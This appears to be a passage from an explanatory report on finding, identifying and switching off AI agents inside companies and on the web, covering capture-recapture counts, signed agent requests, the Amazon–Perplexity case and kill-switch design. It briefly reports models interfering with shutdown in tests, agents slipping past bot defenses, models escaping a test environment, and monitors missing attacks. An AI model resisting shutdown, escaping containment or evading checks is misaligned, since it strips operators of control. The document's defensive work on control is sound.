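If a company searches for agents in two ways, it can use the overlap between the results to estimate how many both searches missed. Biologists use this technique, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks.

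Suppose that a review of access grants finds 120 agents and a scan of computers finds 90, with 60 agents on both lists. The company now knows about 150 different agents, because 120 + 90 − 60 = 150. The review found 60 of the 90 agents that the scan found, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the company's agents, the total is:

120 × 90 ÷ 60 = 180

About 30 agents would then remain unseen.

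This calculation assumes that being on one list makes an agent no more likely to be on the other, which is rarely true. A well-known commercial agent may request an access grant and install itself under a recognizable name, so both searches find it easily, while both may miss a home-made script that uses a personal key.

The company might, for example, actually have 100 conspicuous agents and 150 obscure ones:

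| Type of agent | Actual number | Found by the review | Found by the scan | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 100 | 90 | 60 | 54 |
| Obscure | 150 | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| Total | 250 | 120 | 90 | 60 |

The conspicuous agents make both searches look more thorough than they are. The searches give the same totals as before, so the company would still estimate 180 agents, but it has 250, and 100 of them remain unseen instead of 30.

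If the company can sort the agents it finds into these two types, it can estimate each type separately. The formula then gives 90 × 60 ÷ 54 = 100 conspicuous agents and 30 × 30 ÷ 6 = 150 obscure ones, both of which are correct. No such correction works for agents that neither search can find. If employees also ran 50 agents on personal computers with their own accounts, neither list would include any of them.

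The estimate can also be too high. The review might list an agent under its product name while the scan lists it under a file name, and nobody notices the match. If the company missed 10 of the 60 matches, it would estimate 120 × 90 ÷ 50 = 216 agents. Both searches also need to count the same unit, such as configurations, over the same period. Otherwise, an agent retired between the searches would look like one the second search missed.

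A company can test its searches more directly by planting harmless agents, some of them obscure, and seeing which ones the security team finds. If the team finds 18 of 20 commercial agents but only 4 of 20 scripts, the company's estimate is less reliable for scripts.

### Bans, amnesties and easy registration

In Okta's June survey, the most common response to unsanctioned AI was to block access (35%), while 29% of organizations brought the tool under governance. Blocking makes sense if an unknown agent can move money or change production systems. But some shadow agents do useful work, and The Next Web recommends first finding out what each one can access. An agent that reads only public web pages can wait, while one with access to customer records, source code or financial systems needs attention right away.

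General bans have a weaker record. Okta, which sells software for managing agents, warns that blocking AI tools leads employees to hide their use even more. DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* argues that much the same happens when employers ban AI without offering an alternative, because employees under pressure to work faster know that free tools are available. Canale and Soulis cite a model of workplace AI policies in which prohibition left almost as much risk as the baseline policies did. That result isn't based on observing companies, but it is consistent with Okta's finding that few workers who used unapproved tools were unaware that they needed approval.

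In an amnesty, employees can declare their agents by a certain date without being punished. This could reveal scripts and personal accounts that no scan can find. The manufacturer's developer, for instance, could quickly tell the security team about something it might not discover in a year. Many employees hide their use of AI, so a credible promise not to punish them may matter more than another reminder of the rules. But an amnesty won't reveal agents whose owners have already left, agents that employees don't know are running, or agents created after the deadline.

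Registering an agent has to be easier than avoiding registration. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that creating an agent trigger a record of its owner and purpose and a review of its permissions. If every agent had to wait for a full review, a company would recreate the slow approvals that workers already avoid. A short form could be enough for an agent that reads only public information, and the company could review any agent before giving it access to payments or customer data. It could also give each registered agent a company-paid model key, so that developers using personal keys would have a reason to give them up.

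Canale and Soulis prefer to inform employees rather than block their agents. When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, the user must acknowledge a notice about the company's policy. The notice returns at every scan until the agent is gone, and Canale and Soulis recognize that people may tire of it. Most workers in Okta's survey already knew that approval was required, but 57% found their employer's AI policies unclear, hard to find or nonexistent. A notice that links to a two-minute registration form would probably help more than one that only repeats the policy.

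The manufacturer would do best to start with an amnesty and simple registration, and then have its most sensitive systems block any agent or key missing from the inventory, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise. Blocking them before the amnesty could cut off useful agents whose owners had no chance to register them. Once blocking began, the sales manager's agent would have to be registered to keep reading customer email. The developer's script could still run on a personal key but could no longer reach the accounting system.

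## Can agents be identified when their operators do not cooperate?

The manufacturer can order its employees to register their agents and cut off any agent they don't register. A shop, bank or telephone company can't force a stranger to identify an agent that contacts it. It can only decide what an unidentified visitor may do. This gives it some leverage, because most agents need something from someone else, such as a purchase, a transfer or a phone line. But it often can't tell that a visitor is an agent.

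### Agents that need nobody's permission

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the telephone scammer in their example could avoid being traced by choosing deployers that don't issue IDs or by running the agents without a deployer.

A person with some technical skill can run an agent without a deployer or anyone's permission. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own computer or a rented server. Free programs such as Browser Use and Skyvern then let the model operate a web browser. Such an agent has no deployer to assign it an ID, receive complaints about it or end its session. Registration therefore mainly covers operators who are willing to register or who lose something if they don't.

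Websites have long relied on visitors to identify themselves. A site can publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid, but compliance is voluntary. Each visiting program also sends a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software, but the program can put any text there. Many agents use an ordinary browser on their user's home connection. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) points out that neither the string nor the internet address then distinguishes them from a person.

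A bank is in a stronger position than most websites because an agent has to use somebody's account to move money. The bank can freeze the account without knowing anything about the agent, but this also blocks the customer and any other agents that use the account. If a thief is running the agent, the bank can trace the account only to the victim.

### Making access depend on identification

The main proposal for reaching unwilling operators is to give identified agents better access. Chan and colleagues compare this to the spread of HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. HTTPS gradually became the norm without a central authority forcing websites to adopt it, as browsers began to warn people about sites that lacked it and search engines and other organizations pushed for it.

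Chan and colleagues describe three groups that could apply similar pressure to agents:

- Governments could require banks and other important services to obtain an ID from any agent that makes a large transaction. Many countries already require identity checks for some human transactions.
- Service providers could offer agents a fast, reliable connection that works only with an ID. Since anyone could write a different connection that doesn't ask for one, providers might also have to restrict the underlying service.
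- Large companies could avoid dealing with unidentified agents, and people's own AI assistants could check other agents' IDs and reject unsafe contacts.

Chan and colleagues recommend request limits, which a forum could apply to every visitor without an ID, since few people would notice a limit of ten posts an hour. But such limits do little against an agent that needs to make only one fraudulent transfer.

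A few companies could apply much of this pressure, as browser makers did with HTTPS. Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, found a recognizable anti-bot service on 18.5% of the landing pages it sampled, and Cloudflare accounted for 75.9% of the services Zyte detected. If Cloudflare slowed down unidentified agents by default, many operators would have a reason to identify their agents.

The comparison with HTTPS has an important weakness, because a website can't always tell whether a visitor without an ID is an agent or a person, whereas a browser can always tell whether a site uses HTTPS. Most sites also can't refuse all automated visitors, because these include search engines. By June 2026, automated systems were making 57.4% of requests for web content, according to Cloudflare data reported by PPC Land.

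If services required IDs, people who run their own agents would have to use a deployer or lose access, unless they could get IDs themselves. Chan and colleagues suggest a service like Let's Encrypt, which automated the creation of HTTPS certificates for websites. The software that runs an agent could request and attach an ID automatically. They leave the details open, and one difficulty is that the user would be both the operator and the person who receives complaints. A website could recognize the agent by its ID, but there would be no independent deployer to shut it down.

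### Signed requests from automated visitors

Web Bot Auth, in which an agent signs its web requests, is the most developed system for identifying agents to websites. Meunier and Major (2026), of Cloudflare and Google, set out the current version in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. Their draft comes from an IETF working group, so it is further along than the individual proposals by Hood and Drake, but it is not yet a standard.

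Suppose a company at shopper.example runs shopping agents, and one of them visits store.example:

1. The company creates a private key and publishes the matching public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. The agent sends its request with a signature, the address of the company's website, the time of signing and an expiry time. The signature covers all of these details and the store's domain name.
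3. The store gets the public key from shopper.example, or uses a saved copy, and checks that it matches the signature and that the signature hasn't expired.
4. If the check succeeds, the store can allow, limit or block requests from shopper.example's agents.

The check shows that someone with a key published by shopper.example signed the request, but not who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether the customer authorized the purchase. A company with a bad reputation can also switch to a new address. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the system for honest operators who want websites to recognize their agents.

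The minimum signature doesn't cover the page requested or the contents of the request. Someone who captured a signed request to view a product could attach its signature to a different request to the same store until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. Agents can prevent this reuse by signing more of the request. If someone steals the private key, the company can only remove the matching public key from its website, and each store may keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until it refreshes its saved copy of the public key.

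Web Bot Auth also identifies agents less precisely than Chan and colleagues wanted. The private key belongs to the provider, so thousands of customers' agents may use the same one. If one of them malfunctions, the store can't tell from the signature which customer's agent it was. The store can block all of shopper.example's agents, or complain to the company and hope it can identify the right one from its own records.

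Several large companies have adopted the system. According to *web-bot-auth* (Elimelech, 2026), by March 2026 OpenAI was signing requests from its Operator agent, Google was experimenting with signing, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Amazon's web firewall could check signatures. Akamai, which delivers web content for other companies, also checks signatures and lets its customers decide whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the agents that send them.

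Still, most web requests have no signature, and Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature reveals nothing about the sender. The sender could be a person, an honest agent that doesn't use the system, or an agent trying to hide. A store that refused all unsigned requests today would turn away its human customers, so the pressure that Chan and colleagues describe depends on some other way to tell people from agents.

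### Amazon and Perplexity

A lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity concerns an agent that didn't identify itself. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. The assistant runs in the browser on the user's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site.

Amazon told Perplexity both before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's agents weren't allowed in its store. Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string that would have shown when Comet's assistant was active and let Amazon block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, both aimed mainly at hacking, alleging that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user. According to Mondaq, Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing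 product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems while the case continued. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Chesney did not consider a customer's permission enough, because Amazon itself had not authorized the access. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended the order during the appeal and overturned it on August 4.

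The appeals court's decision in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Amazon argued that Perplexity had, because its servers directed the assistant. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. Judge Smith, writing for the court, concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers had only received screenshots from the user's computer and sent back instructions, which the court did not consider entering Amazon's computers. Smith also warned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

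The ruling doesn't give companies a general right to hide their agents. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and whether a company with more control over its agent might count as accessing the site. The result could be different for an agent that runs on its provider's servers, because those servers would contact Amazon directly. Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for customers. Amazon could presumably require customers to use only agents that identify themselves, and close the accounts of customers who don't comply.

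Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its August ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Perplexity's assistant can therefore keep shopping on Amazon for now. The August ruling concerned only the temporary order and sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether Perplexity had broken the law.

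### Agents that pass as people

Amazon or any other site can enforce a rule against unidentified agents only if it can detect them. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that common defenses miss many agents, but that better detection is possible.

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, set up test websites with different defenses and sent six AI agents to them. The defenses included CAPTCHAs (tests meant to separate people from software), calculations that a visitor's computer must complete to enter, and Cloudflare's free tools. Some agents got past every defense. But the researchers could distinguish all six from people, and from one another, by combining details of their network connections, requests and browsers. Attempts to hide often made an agent easier to detect, perhaps because they produced combinations of settings that ordinary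 browsers don't have.

Wang and colleagues recorded how AI agents and people behaved while booking flights, shopping or posting on a forum on a test website. The recordings covered 1,000 visits by each of seven agents, including Comet, and 546 visits by 56 students. Browser details were of limited use when several agents shared them, but behavior was distinctive. For example, some agents pasted text instead of typing it, or jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A program trained on these differences detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one.

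These results probably overstate how well a busy website could identify agents. Wang and colleagues trained and tested their program on the same seven agents, and Fayolle and colleagues used their own computers to represent human visitors. Real visitors are more varied, and someone using a password manager or a screen reader may paste text or jump between fields as an agent does. If a shop with 50,000 human visitors a day wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would inconvenience 500 people daily. Operators can also adapt, and Wang and colleagues expect that future agents may behave more like people.

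Even perfect detection would reveal only the type of agent. A shop might learn that a visitor is using Comet, but not who that visitor is or which of many Comet users caused a problem last week. Detection is therefore most useful for deciding when to ask for an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest that visitors who fail a CAPTCHA could have to show an ID or accept restrictions. They see this as a temporary measure until people can reliably prove that they are human without revealing who they are. Even then, an agent working in its user's browser might be able to present the user's proof.

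### Borrowed identifiers and small operators

An operator who can't get a good ID might borrow one. The signatures that protect against a copied ID don't prevent this, because the owner could hand over the private key or have their own agent make a purchase and pass on the goods. Chan and colleagues compare this to an adult buying alcohol for a minor, which is hard to track or prevent. They expect some owners to refuse because the borrower could permanently damage the ID's reputation, but they don't know how common or harmful lending would be.

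Payment could overcome that reluctance. Fayolle and colleagues note that attackers already use "CAPTCHA farms", where poorly paid workers solve the tests for bots. People could similarly rent out their agents' IDs. Services could make this less profitable by limiting how much each ID can do. For example, if a ticket seller allowed four tickets per ID, a reseller would need to rent 100 IDs to buy 400 tickets.

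Stricter checks also exclude honest people. In *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth*, an individual proposal to the IETF, Singh (2026) argues that many small businesses, researchers and hobbyists can't easily sign their agents' requests because they have no stable website where they can publish a key. Websites may then treat their agents as anonymous bots, however well the agents behave. Some sites keep lists of approved agents, but Singh expects those lists to cover tens of large services, not hundreds of thousands of small operators. A hosting company can sign requests for the agents it runs, but an agent loses that identity if it moves to another host.

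Singh, who runs software of this kind, proposes shared directories that publish keys for many small operators. Each operator would keep its private key, so someone who broke into the directory couldn't sign requests with the operators' existing keys. This is close to the automatic service Chan and colleagues suggested. But at least one widely used checking system treats all the keys in a directory as one agent, so if one of 500 operators sent spam, websites might block the other 499 too. Singh recommends giving each operator a separate web address within the directory, which works with existing systems.

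Spammers can get free, automatic IDs as easily as anyone else, and can request new ones when they lose them. Requiring proof of legal identity would make replacement harder, but it would exclude some honest operators and raise the privacy problems described earlier. Singh would let directories offer several levels of proof, from possession of a key to verified legal identity. Websites could then ask for more proof where an agent could do more harm. A forum might accept a key alone and limit the agent to a few posts an hour, while a telephone company might require a verified legal identity before letting an agent call thousands of people.

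## How is a single running agent switched off?

A bank that can't reach an agent's operator can only refuse the agent's requests. The operator can do more because it controls several things the agent needs. The manufacturer can use the four methods listed in the invoice agent's inventory record, and it can also cut off the agent's access to its model. It will usually need several of these methods, because each one alone leaves something running.

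### Five places to stop an agent

| Where | Who can act | How fast it works | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The operator, or whoever administers the machine | Within seconds if the machine ends the process; a request to cancel may take longer or fail | Subagents elsewhere, queued jobs, unexpired tokens and the next scheduled run |
| Credentials | Whoever issued them | At the next request if services check for revocation; otherwise when the token expires | Work on the agent's own machine, and tools that use other credentials |
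| Model access | The model provider, or whoever runs the gateway between agent and model | At the next model call | Scripts and tool requests already under way |
| Tool server or network | The tool server's operator, the network team or the service at the other end | At the next request, once the new rule is in force | Local work, and actions that a service has already accepted |
| Schedules and triggers | The operator, or the administrator of the software that starts the agent | Before the next start | The current run |

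When a company cuts off an agent's access to its model, the agent can't choose another step, but its program can still finish the last one. If the model's last response was a script that pays 40 invoices, the script can pay all 40 without calling the model again. *Kill switches for autonomous AI agents*, a personal web page, points out a similar problem with ending the process, which may not block a queued retry.

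For the invoice agent, the tool server is the best place to act first. It holds the bank key that the invoice, refund and travel expense agents share, so a rule there can refuse the invoice agent's payments and let the other two continue. This works only if the tool server can tell the three agents apart.

A person often has to start the shutdown. Okta's kill switch, for example, is manual, and the company advises customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions. Okta's procedure includes disabling the agent's authorization server, so any other agents that get their tokens from that server will soon stop working too.

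Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so the switch has to be something the agent can't change. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, describes a simple version in which the agent's program reads a protected stop flag before each step. The program also stops after 50 steps, in case nobody sets the flag. Because it reads the flag only between steps, a slow tool finishes its work before the agent stops. The sample code keeps the agent running if the flag is missing, but the post recommends that real systems stop if they can't read the switch.

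### Actions that land after a stop

Many developers build agents with a framework, a library of ready-made code that usually includes ways to cancel or pause a run. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six frameworks: LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Each of the main tests ran a tiny workflow with no AI model. The workflow's tool logged its action at the moment it acted, which showed whether the action came before or after the framework reported a stop.

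In all six frameworks, an action could still take effect after the framework reported the run as cancelled. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a separate thread (a part of the program that runs alongside the main part) that the cancellation didn't reach. Three of the five stopped cleanly when the tool was written so that Python could interrupt it. The JavaScript version of LangGraph failed even with an interruptible tool. Whether cancelling works can therefore depend on a programming choice that the person cancelling the run can't see.

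Time limits had similar problems. In both versions of LangGraph and in Microsoft Agent Framework, an action could still take effect after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only once the late action had finished. OpenAI's framework did not allow a time limit on a tool it couldn't interrupt, which at least warns the developer.

Pausing an agent for approval didn't always hold back its other actions. Suppose the invoice agent asks a clerk to approve a payment and, in the same step, emails the supplier to say the money is coming. All five frameworks that offer approval before an action could send the email during the pause, and the clerk couldn't recall it by rejecting the payment. When Khan connected real models, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. The tasks were written to make it possible, but in a more natural set of customer service tasks, the models made their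 changes one at a time.

Khan's remedy is to make every action pass through a gate outside the framework. The gate blocked every failure found in the tests and added about a millisecond to each action. However, it can't block a tool that has another route to the outside world.

Work that an agent has already sent outside the company is harder to stop. Suppose the invoice agent instructs the bank at 3:00 to make a payment at 5:00. At 4:00 the manufacturer cancels the run, revokes the token and confirms that the process has ended. The bank still pays at 5:00, because it accepted the instruction while the token was valid and has no reason to check the token again.

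*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) analyzes a similar case with a queue and a reservation. It also lists other things that can outlast an agent, including timers, retries and programs that wait for an outside event. The Model Context Protocol and A2A both treat cancellation as a request to cooperate, so a reply of "cancelled" doesn't prove that the underlying work has stopped.

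They recommend a block, called a fence, at the service that would carry out the action. In their small test suite, a late action went through in the two runs that relied on cancellation alone, and in a run that withdrew the agent's authority without telling the receiving service to refuse old work. The service rejected the late action in both runs that combined the withdrawal with a fence. For the scheduled payment, this means asking the bank to cancel the instruction itself.

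### Coordinated shutdown

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, proposes a "coordinated shutdown" that covers everything an agent has set in motion. The proposal concerns agents under test, but agents in ordinary use leave the same four kinds of work behind:

- **Delegated tasks.** The invoice agent may have asked a subagent to check a supplier's address, and that subagent may run on another machine.
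- **Scheduled jobs.** A reminder to retry failed payments at midnight will start a new run.
- **Shared memory.** A false note about a supplier's bank account can mislead the next run, or another agent that reads the same notes.
- **Programs that act when the agent goes silent.** The manufacturer might have a backup program that expects a signal from the agent every minute and starts a second copy if the signal stops. Ending the first copy would then start another one with the same fault.

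The shutdown system needs a record of the work each agent starts or delegates, and the agent must not be able to edit that record. For the invoice agent, the steps could go in this order:

1. Refuse its payment requests at the tool server, but let its regular signal through.
2. Use the task records and delegation chain to find its subagents, queued jobs, schedules and any program that watches for its signal.
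3. Pause the mailbox trigger, disable the schedules and switch off the backup program. If invoices can't wait, have a trusted replacement ready.
4. Freeze the process if the platform allows it, and copy the agent's context, memory, logs and pending tasks to storage that it can't reach.
5. Cancel the subagents and queued jobs, and revoke their tokens along with the agent's own.
6. End the process.
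7. Isolate the notes and records that the agent changed since it last worked correctly.
8. Cancel, reverse or complete any half-finished transactions.
9. Check from outside that nothing is still running.

The payment block comes first because the next steps take time. It should stop only payments, since cutting the agent's whole network connection could also cut the signal and start the backup copy. If nobody knows how the agent is making payments, the company may have to end the process immediately and lose anything held only in its working memory.

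**Subagents.** *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking an agent's authority should also cancel every credential derived from it, including those of its subagents. *VERA* (2026) warns that this can stop too many agents or too few. If a company's invoice agent and refund agent share an address-checking subagent, cancelling the credentials of all the invoice agent's subagents would interrupt refunds. If the cancellation only reaches agents within the company, a subagent at another company keeps its access.

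*VERA* would stop only the agents that have no other source of authority. Let G be the network of delegations and e the delegation that the company withdraws. Let reach(G) be all the agents that can trace their authority back to a legitimate source. The agents to stop are then:

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

These are the agents that had authority before the withdrawal and have none after it. The address checker isn't among them, because it still has authority from the refund agent. But it may be partway through a task for the invoice agent and could finish it under the refund agent's authority. Zhu and Wang would therefore end that task and let the address checker continue only with work that the refund agent's authority covers.

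Deleting a false note may destroy the only record of where it came from. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends isolating harmful material and recording its origins before deleting anything. The search for this material should include summaries, saved plans, permissions and files shared with other agents, because a false bank account number may survive in a summary after someone deletes the original note. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) similarly suggests tracing everything a code-writing agent has contributed since its last known good state, and withholding it until someone has checked it again.

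After switching off an agent that handles payments, staff can delete its draft payments and can usually cancel scheduled ones. A completed transfer may need a recall request, which the receiving bank can refuse. Staff should also compare the accounting system's records with the bank's, because an invoice may be marked as paid even though the agent stopped before sending the money.

Simply resuming the agent can make things worse. Khan found that in both versions of LangGraph, a run that resumed after an approval pause repeated any action it had taken earlier in the same step. If that action was a payment, the supplier would be paid twice. A unique reference number on each payment lets the bank recognize and refuse the duplicate.

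If another agent does the clean-up, a person should check the result. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested agents on incidents where something harmful was already in the system. The agents often identified the problem but left the unsafe token, policy or memory in place, or wrote a report without finishing the repair.

### How many actions get through

A simple formula estimates how many actions an agent takes between the start of a fault and the end of the shutdown:

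actions = rate × (detection time + decision time + propagation time)

Detection time runs from the start of the fault until a person or monitor detects it. Decision time lasts until someone orders the stop. Propagation time lasts until every service refuses the agent's requests.

Suppose an agent acts every 3 seconds, or 20 times a minute. Detection takes 10 minutes and the decision takes 5, so the agent has already taken 300 actions when an administrator revokes its token. What happens next depends on how services treat the revoked token:

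| What services do | Propagation time | Actions after revocation | Total actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the token until it expires in an hour | 60 minutes | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Accept the token until it expires in 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 100 | 400 |
| Use a list of revoked tokens that may be a minute old | 1 minute | 20 | 320 |
| Check the token's current status at every call | Almost none | 0 | 300 |

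Services that run a check at every call refuse a switched-off agent's new actions at once, although an action already in progress may still finish. The check adds a short delay to every request and depends on the checking service being available. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes these drawbacks as acceptable in most cases. It also discusses five-minute tokens, which avoid the check at each call but require the agent to keep renewing its access.

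A company could instead limit the number of actions per token. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) points out that with a time limit, a faster agent can do more damage before its token expires. If a token allows 50 actions, the agent can take at most 50 more after revocation, whatever its speed. The agent in the example would need to renew its token every two and a half minutes. In a simulation of an agent making 100 calls per time step, a token that lasted 60 steps allowed 6,000 unauthorized calls, while a 50-action token allowed 50. The limit applies to each permission separately, so an agent with three such tokens could take 150 actions.

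Many companies switch software features off with a flag, a setting that their programs check from time to time. *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (2026) estimates how long a change to the flag takes to reach a running agent. Sending the change takes about 0.2 seconds, and copying it to other regions takes up to 3 seconds. A cached copy may be 60 seconds old, and the agent's program may check that copy only once every 60 seconds. In the worst case, these delays add up to about 123 seconds, in which time the agent in the paper's example would take 41 more actions.

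A revocation can also get stuck without anyone noticing. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) sent revocations to two servers that were each supposed to pass them on to four tool gateways. The researchers had cut the link between one server and its gateways. Both servers still confirmed that they had received and saved the message, but the four disconnected gateways kept accepting the agent's old permission. In each of 30 trials, 112 of 225 calls went through, and a repeat on a second set of machines gave the same result.

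The experiment shows that an administrator could see two confirmations while half of the agent's calls still work. It doesn't show how often such faults happen, because the 112 calls were exactly those assigned to the disconnected gateways. In a smaller test with a live agent, gateways that had received the revocation denied all 31 later calls. With the link cut, the agent made 344 later calls, which led to 145 changes to files and databases.

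**Detection.** Once services check every call, faster revocation can't help much, because nearly all the actions an agent can still take result from slow detection or decisions. *AIR* (2026), a system that handles agent incidents automatically, took only a small fraction of an agent's running time to decide whether an incident had occurred. But that measurement starts when the agent triggers a rule, so it leaves out the time before that and any fault that no rule covers. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials, according to Axios. The monitoring missed the same 20 attacks in every trial and caught only eight every time.

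**Decision.** A company can save time by deciding in advance when to stop an agent automatically, for example after 30 payments in ten minutes. However, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that stopping an agent can be a mistake if it is working normally or if someone acts before the problem is clear. Automatic stops are easiest to justify when a false alarm does little harm. For instance, the manufacturer could automatically suspend payments to new bank accounts and let a person decide whether to stop the whole agent.

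**Holding actions back.** Instead of speeding up the switch, a company can delay the agent's actions. If the actions in the example were payments and the company held each one for two hours, all 1,500 would still be waiting when the token expired, and staff could cancel the bad ones. Most suppliers wouldn't notice a two-hour delay. A delay wouldn't work for an agent that answers customers in a live chat.

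### Stopping tools from NVIDIA and CrowdStrike

AI chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) announced its Open Agent Safety Platform on September 28. It combines OpenShell, free software that runs each agent in an isolated sandbox, with Sentry, a monitor on separate hardware. NVIDIA places OpenShell's controls in the sandbox instead of in the model or the application, so the agent can't get past them by persuasion or switch them off.

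OpenShell is well suited to stopping one agent because it starts a separate supervisor program for each. According to *Airlock* (2026), the supervisor is the agent's only connection to the network. It checks every outgoing request against the company's rules, adds the necessary credential and opens the connection. Closing one supervisor's connections would cut its agent off from its tools and any outside model while other agents kept running. Doing so wouldn't stop a payment that the bank had already accepted. A version released on October 27 also lets users suspend and resume a sandbox, according to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*, so staff could pause an agent before deciding whether to end it.

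Sentry runs on NVIDIA's BlueField-4 data processing units, which are separate from the processor that runs the agent. NVIDIA says Sentry can isolate and stop an agent within milliseconds if it tries to cross its software boundary (Lacsina, 2026, *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue*). But Sentry enforces limits the company set in advance. If the invoice agent uses its permitted bank connection to pay the wrong account, it may not cross any boundary. Someone would still have to notice the mistake, which could take much longer.

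There is little evidence about the platform from outside NVIDIA. The company says the platform could have prevented an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and accessed systems at the AI company Hugging Face, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026), but this is a judgment about a past event, not a test result. The nearest outside test is of NemoClaw, which *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes as a package that NVIDIA announced in March and that includes OpenShell. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) found that NemoClaw's extra protections changed the overall security results by only a few percentage points. The test predates the September platform and did not measure how fast Sentry can stop an agent.

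CrowdStrike, a security company, released its AI Kill Switch on November 3. The switch blocks one agent's access to its models through CrowdStrike's gateway or a compatible one from another company, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026). It doesn't shut down the model provider, and it can't block an agent that reaches its model some other way, such as a developer's script with a personal key.

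CrowdStrike's press release, quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), describes ending an agent where it runs, preventing it from starting again and cutting off its network access. At launch, however, the tool could only block access to models, which CrowdStrike (2026) describes as a foundation for wider containment. CrowdStrike was still developing controls for computers, cloud services, identities, business software and browsers, and EconoTimes reports that it gave no release date for the feature that ends an agent's process.

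An administrator has to trigger the switch, and the system records each use. CrowdStrike's gateway was still in pre-beta when the company introduced the surrounding product, Falcon Guardian, on September 1, according to EconoTimes' *Falcon Guardian Adds Runtime Controls to CrowdStrike's AI Security Tools* (2026). Outside analysts have offered opinions on the switch rather than test results. Apeksha Kaushik of the research company Gartner called it "an emergency brake, not a rewind button", and other analysts quoted by Slashdot expected its effectiveness to become clear only after extensive use.

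CrowdStrike's current switch could stop the manufacturer's invoice agent from planning more payments, while OpenShell could also block payments that a running script tries to send. Neither would cancel the payment scheduled for 5:00.

### Rehearsing a shutdown

The manufacturer can test its shutdown on a copy of the invoice agent that uses fake invoices and a test bank connection. The copy should have a subagent, a scheduled payment, a saved note and a backup program that watches for the agent's signal, because each of these could outlast the agent. Someone outside the response team then plants a fault, such as an invoice with the wrong bank account. The person on call has to stop the agent with only its inventory record and the company's written procedure.

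The team should make at least one attempt while a tool is partway through an action, because Khan's tests exposed the cancellation failures at that point. It should record detection, decision and propagation times separately, then compare the formula's prediction with the number of payments at the test bank. If the agent makes 20 payments a minute and the three times are 6 minutes, 3 minutes and 45 seconds, the bank should have about 195 payments. If it has 230, the team needs to find out where the other 35 came from. They may have come from a second copy of the agent or a queue that nobody stopped.

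The agent's own log isn't good evidence that it has stopped. Liu and colleagues would decide in advance which gateways to check, which calls to try and how long to watch. The shutdown counts as complete only if every gateway confirms the block and a separate check of the files and databases finds no further changes. A late confirmation doesn't reverse a payment that has already gone through. The team could also repeat the experiment while preventing one gateway from receiving the revocation, to see whether anyone notices.

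The team should watch for longer than the longest retry interval. If a failed payment retries every 30 minutes, ten minutes without activity prove little. A weekly job is easier to find by inspecting the schedule. Zhu and Wang recommend recording the result as "stopped", "not stopped" or "unknown", and never treating a lack of response from a service as proof that it has stopped. If the bank's system doesn't show whether a scheduled payment is still pending, the result is "unknown", and someone has to phone the bank.

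The refund and travel expense agents should keep working throughout the drill. If they fail, the shutdown method stops all three agents instead of only the intended one.

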